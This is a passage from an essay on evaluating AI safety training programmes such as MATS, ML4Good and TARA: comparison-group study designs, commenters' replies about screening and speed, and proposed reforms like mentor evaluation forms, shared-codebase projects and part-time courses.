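MATS also has no single cutoff for admission. In summer 2026 its combined score only decided which experimental applicants reached the mentors, and the mentors chose hardly anyone near the bottom of that group, so most applicants just above and just below the line got no place. The waiting list would be a better comparison group. It had about 63 applicants that summer, whom mentors wanted but had not ranked highly enough for a first offer. Following them for eighteen months would cost little, though some may have got places later.

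Many rejected applicants join another fellowship, so even a perfect study would show what MATS adds over the next-best option rather than over no fellowship. It also couldn't show whether an alumnus took a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled, a problem Thomas-Walters raises herself. This problem is serious in a field with thousands of junior researchers and few openings, and resolving it would mean asking employers who else was on the shortlist.

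### The replies

Kidd replied in the comments that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. A commenter objected that choosing between grants, as a funder does, is different from measuring what one programme causes. Unpublished studies also can't help students choose a programme or help other programmes improve. Kidd suspected that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, so the link between small budgets and openness might be weak evidence about anyone's honesty.

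One commenter, who compared the field unfavourably with global health, wanted MATS to choose randomly among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers, that MATS can't make them take fellows they don't want, and that good mentors are much rarer than good fellows. He also thought that with only a few years left before very powerful AI, every cohort mattered, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months. These are decent reasons not to run a lottery, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, they don't apply to her study, which would look back at past applicants and change nothing for mentors or fellows.

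Kidd's more interesting reply was that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety careers faster, and doesn't claim that every hire would otherwise have been lost. That is a reasonable aim if time is short, and it is easy to test. First-job dates are usually public, so the same comparison of near-misses would show how many months a place in the program saves. The existing evidence on speed is modest. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Alumni who thought their paper would never have appeared without MATS may have chosen neither answer.

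Someone who rates applicants for ML4Good's bootcamps argued that the study would look at the wrong people. In their experience, a bootcamp of 15 is mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, so comparing applicants near the admission cutoff would not show how the bootcamp affects those three. When another commenter raised a similar worry, Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change more for people near the cutoff.

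Both arguments depend on how well anyone can spot the best people in advance. The ML4Good rater had never known someone admitted near the bottom to end up among the top performers. But Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers early on and later revised the ratings with hindsight. The two strongest performers had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If that is typical, some future top performers are close to the admission cutoff, and a large enough study of applicants near it would include them. A funder could still use such a study to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it would be a poor guide to whether the programme should exist.

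The reply about screening seems to me the strongest, since a programme that taught nothing could still save employers a lot of senior staff time. Thomas-Walters accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. A programme that defends itself this way should say that it is a screen, and funders should compare its cost with the cost of a work test.

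ML4Good responded by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, including a response rate and a full cost per outcome. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good hoped to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

### Which reforms fit which gap

The employers Teichman interviewed for MATS in late 2025 suggested improvements. Most of these would help employers judge candidates, and only some would teach candidates anything.

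Some people wanted longer fellowships, to see who could work independently. The funded extension at MATS already gives most fellows the time, but more time under the same close supervision wouldn't show much about independence. A mentor who chose the question for the first project could ask the fellow to find, scope and defend the second, and the mentor could then write down how it went. This would give the fellow practice in research taste and produce evidence of it, though some projects would fail.

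Four-week work trials would let employers see many more people, and an engineer might manage one on annual leave. But the trials only screen candidates, and someone has to supervise all the extra people. They suit engineering posts, where four weeks is long enough to see whether a person can navigate unfamiliar code. They would be a poor way to judge research taste, because learning whether a question was worth asking can take longer.

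Standard evaluations from mentors would need the fewest resources. Employers already trust a reference from a safety researcher whose standards they know, and a common form covering research taste, speed, communication and independence would extend that trust to mentors they don't know. But the four marks MATS already collects from mentors mostly rise and fall together, so a longer form would probably repeat the same overall impression. Mentors would also inflate their marks over time once they knew that jobs depended on them, as professors have done with references. The form would be more useful if mentors described specific incidents on it, such as the last time the fellow dropped an idea unprompted, and if employers could see how each mentor had marked previous fellows.

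Working in shared codebases addresses a gap that the other reforms only measure. Employers suggested giving fellows access to computing clusters and large model codebases, where they would submit changes for review and coordinate with other people's work. This can't fully reproduce work inside an AI company, and reviewing a beginner's changes takes an experienced engineer's time. Some TARA participants have already done a version that needs fewer resources, with projects on Inspect Evals, a shared collection of AI evaluations, and Neuronpedia, a public interpretability tool. Other people use both, so a badly organised contribution causes them trouble. Agents now write much of the code, and employers said juniors were bad at judging it, so programmes could also have newcomers review an agent's changes.

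Part-time courses would mainly widen access. TARA ran its first course in Sydney and Melbourne over 14 full Saturdays from March to May 2025. It accepted 21 of 46 applicants without an interview or a coding test, so selection explains less of its results than of ARENA's. Nineteen finished, perhaps helped by a deposit of 150 Australian dollars that they got back with a little extra. The course cost about 900 Australian dollars a person, though volunteers did much of the organising and the rooms were free. By the time of TARA's report, one participant had an offer from a research programme and three had part-time AI safety roles that TARA credits to their projects.

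That is a good return on a small budget, if the organisers are right about the cause. They had to leave out reinforcement learning because the whole ARENA curriculum would have taken 25 Saturdays. Skill levels varied so much that some participants felt held back by their partners. Fifteen of the 19 said they were more motivated to work in AI safety afterwards, which is weak evidence that a technical course can affect motivation, although all of them had already applied to an AI safety course.

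For an experienced engineer, a programme's contents matter as much as its timetable. Someone who has built software for ten years may need the machine-learning exercises, but usually has more to learn about which failures researchers fear and why. Few programmes start with those questions. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* names only one route for mid-career professionals, a workshop that may never run again, and suggests seeking such people out instead of waiting for them to apply. Its model is Praxis, an event whose organisers approached champion debaters and introduced them to AI safety.

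A course like TARA could take in engineers found this way without asking them to leave their jobs. Its organisers already want to add talks by researchers, links to ongoing projects and introductions to people in the field. They have also considered cutting the least useful programming problems, which could free Saturday hours for the arguments about risk.
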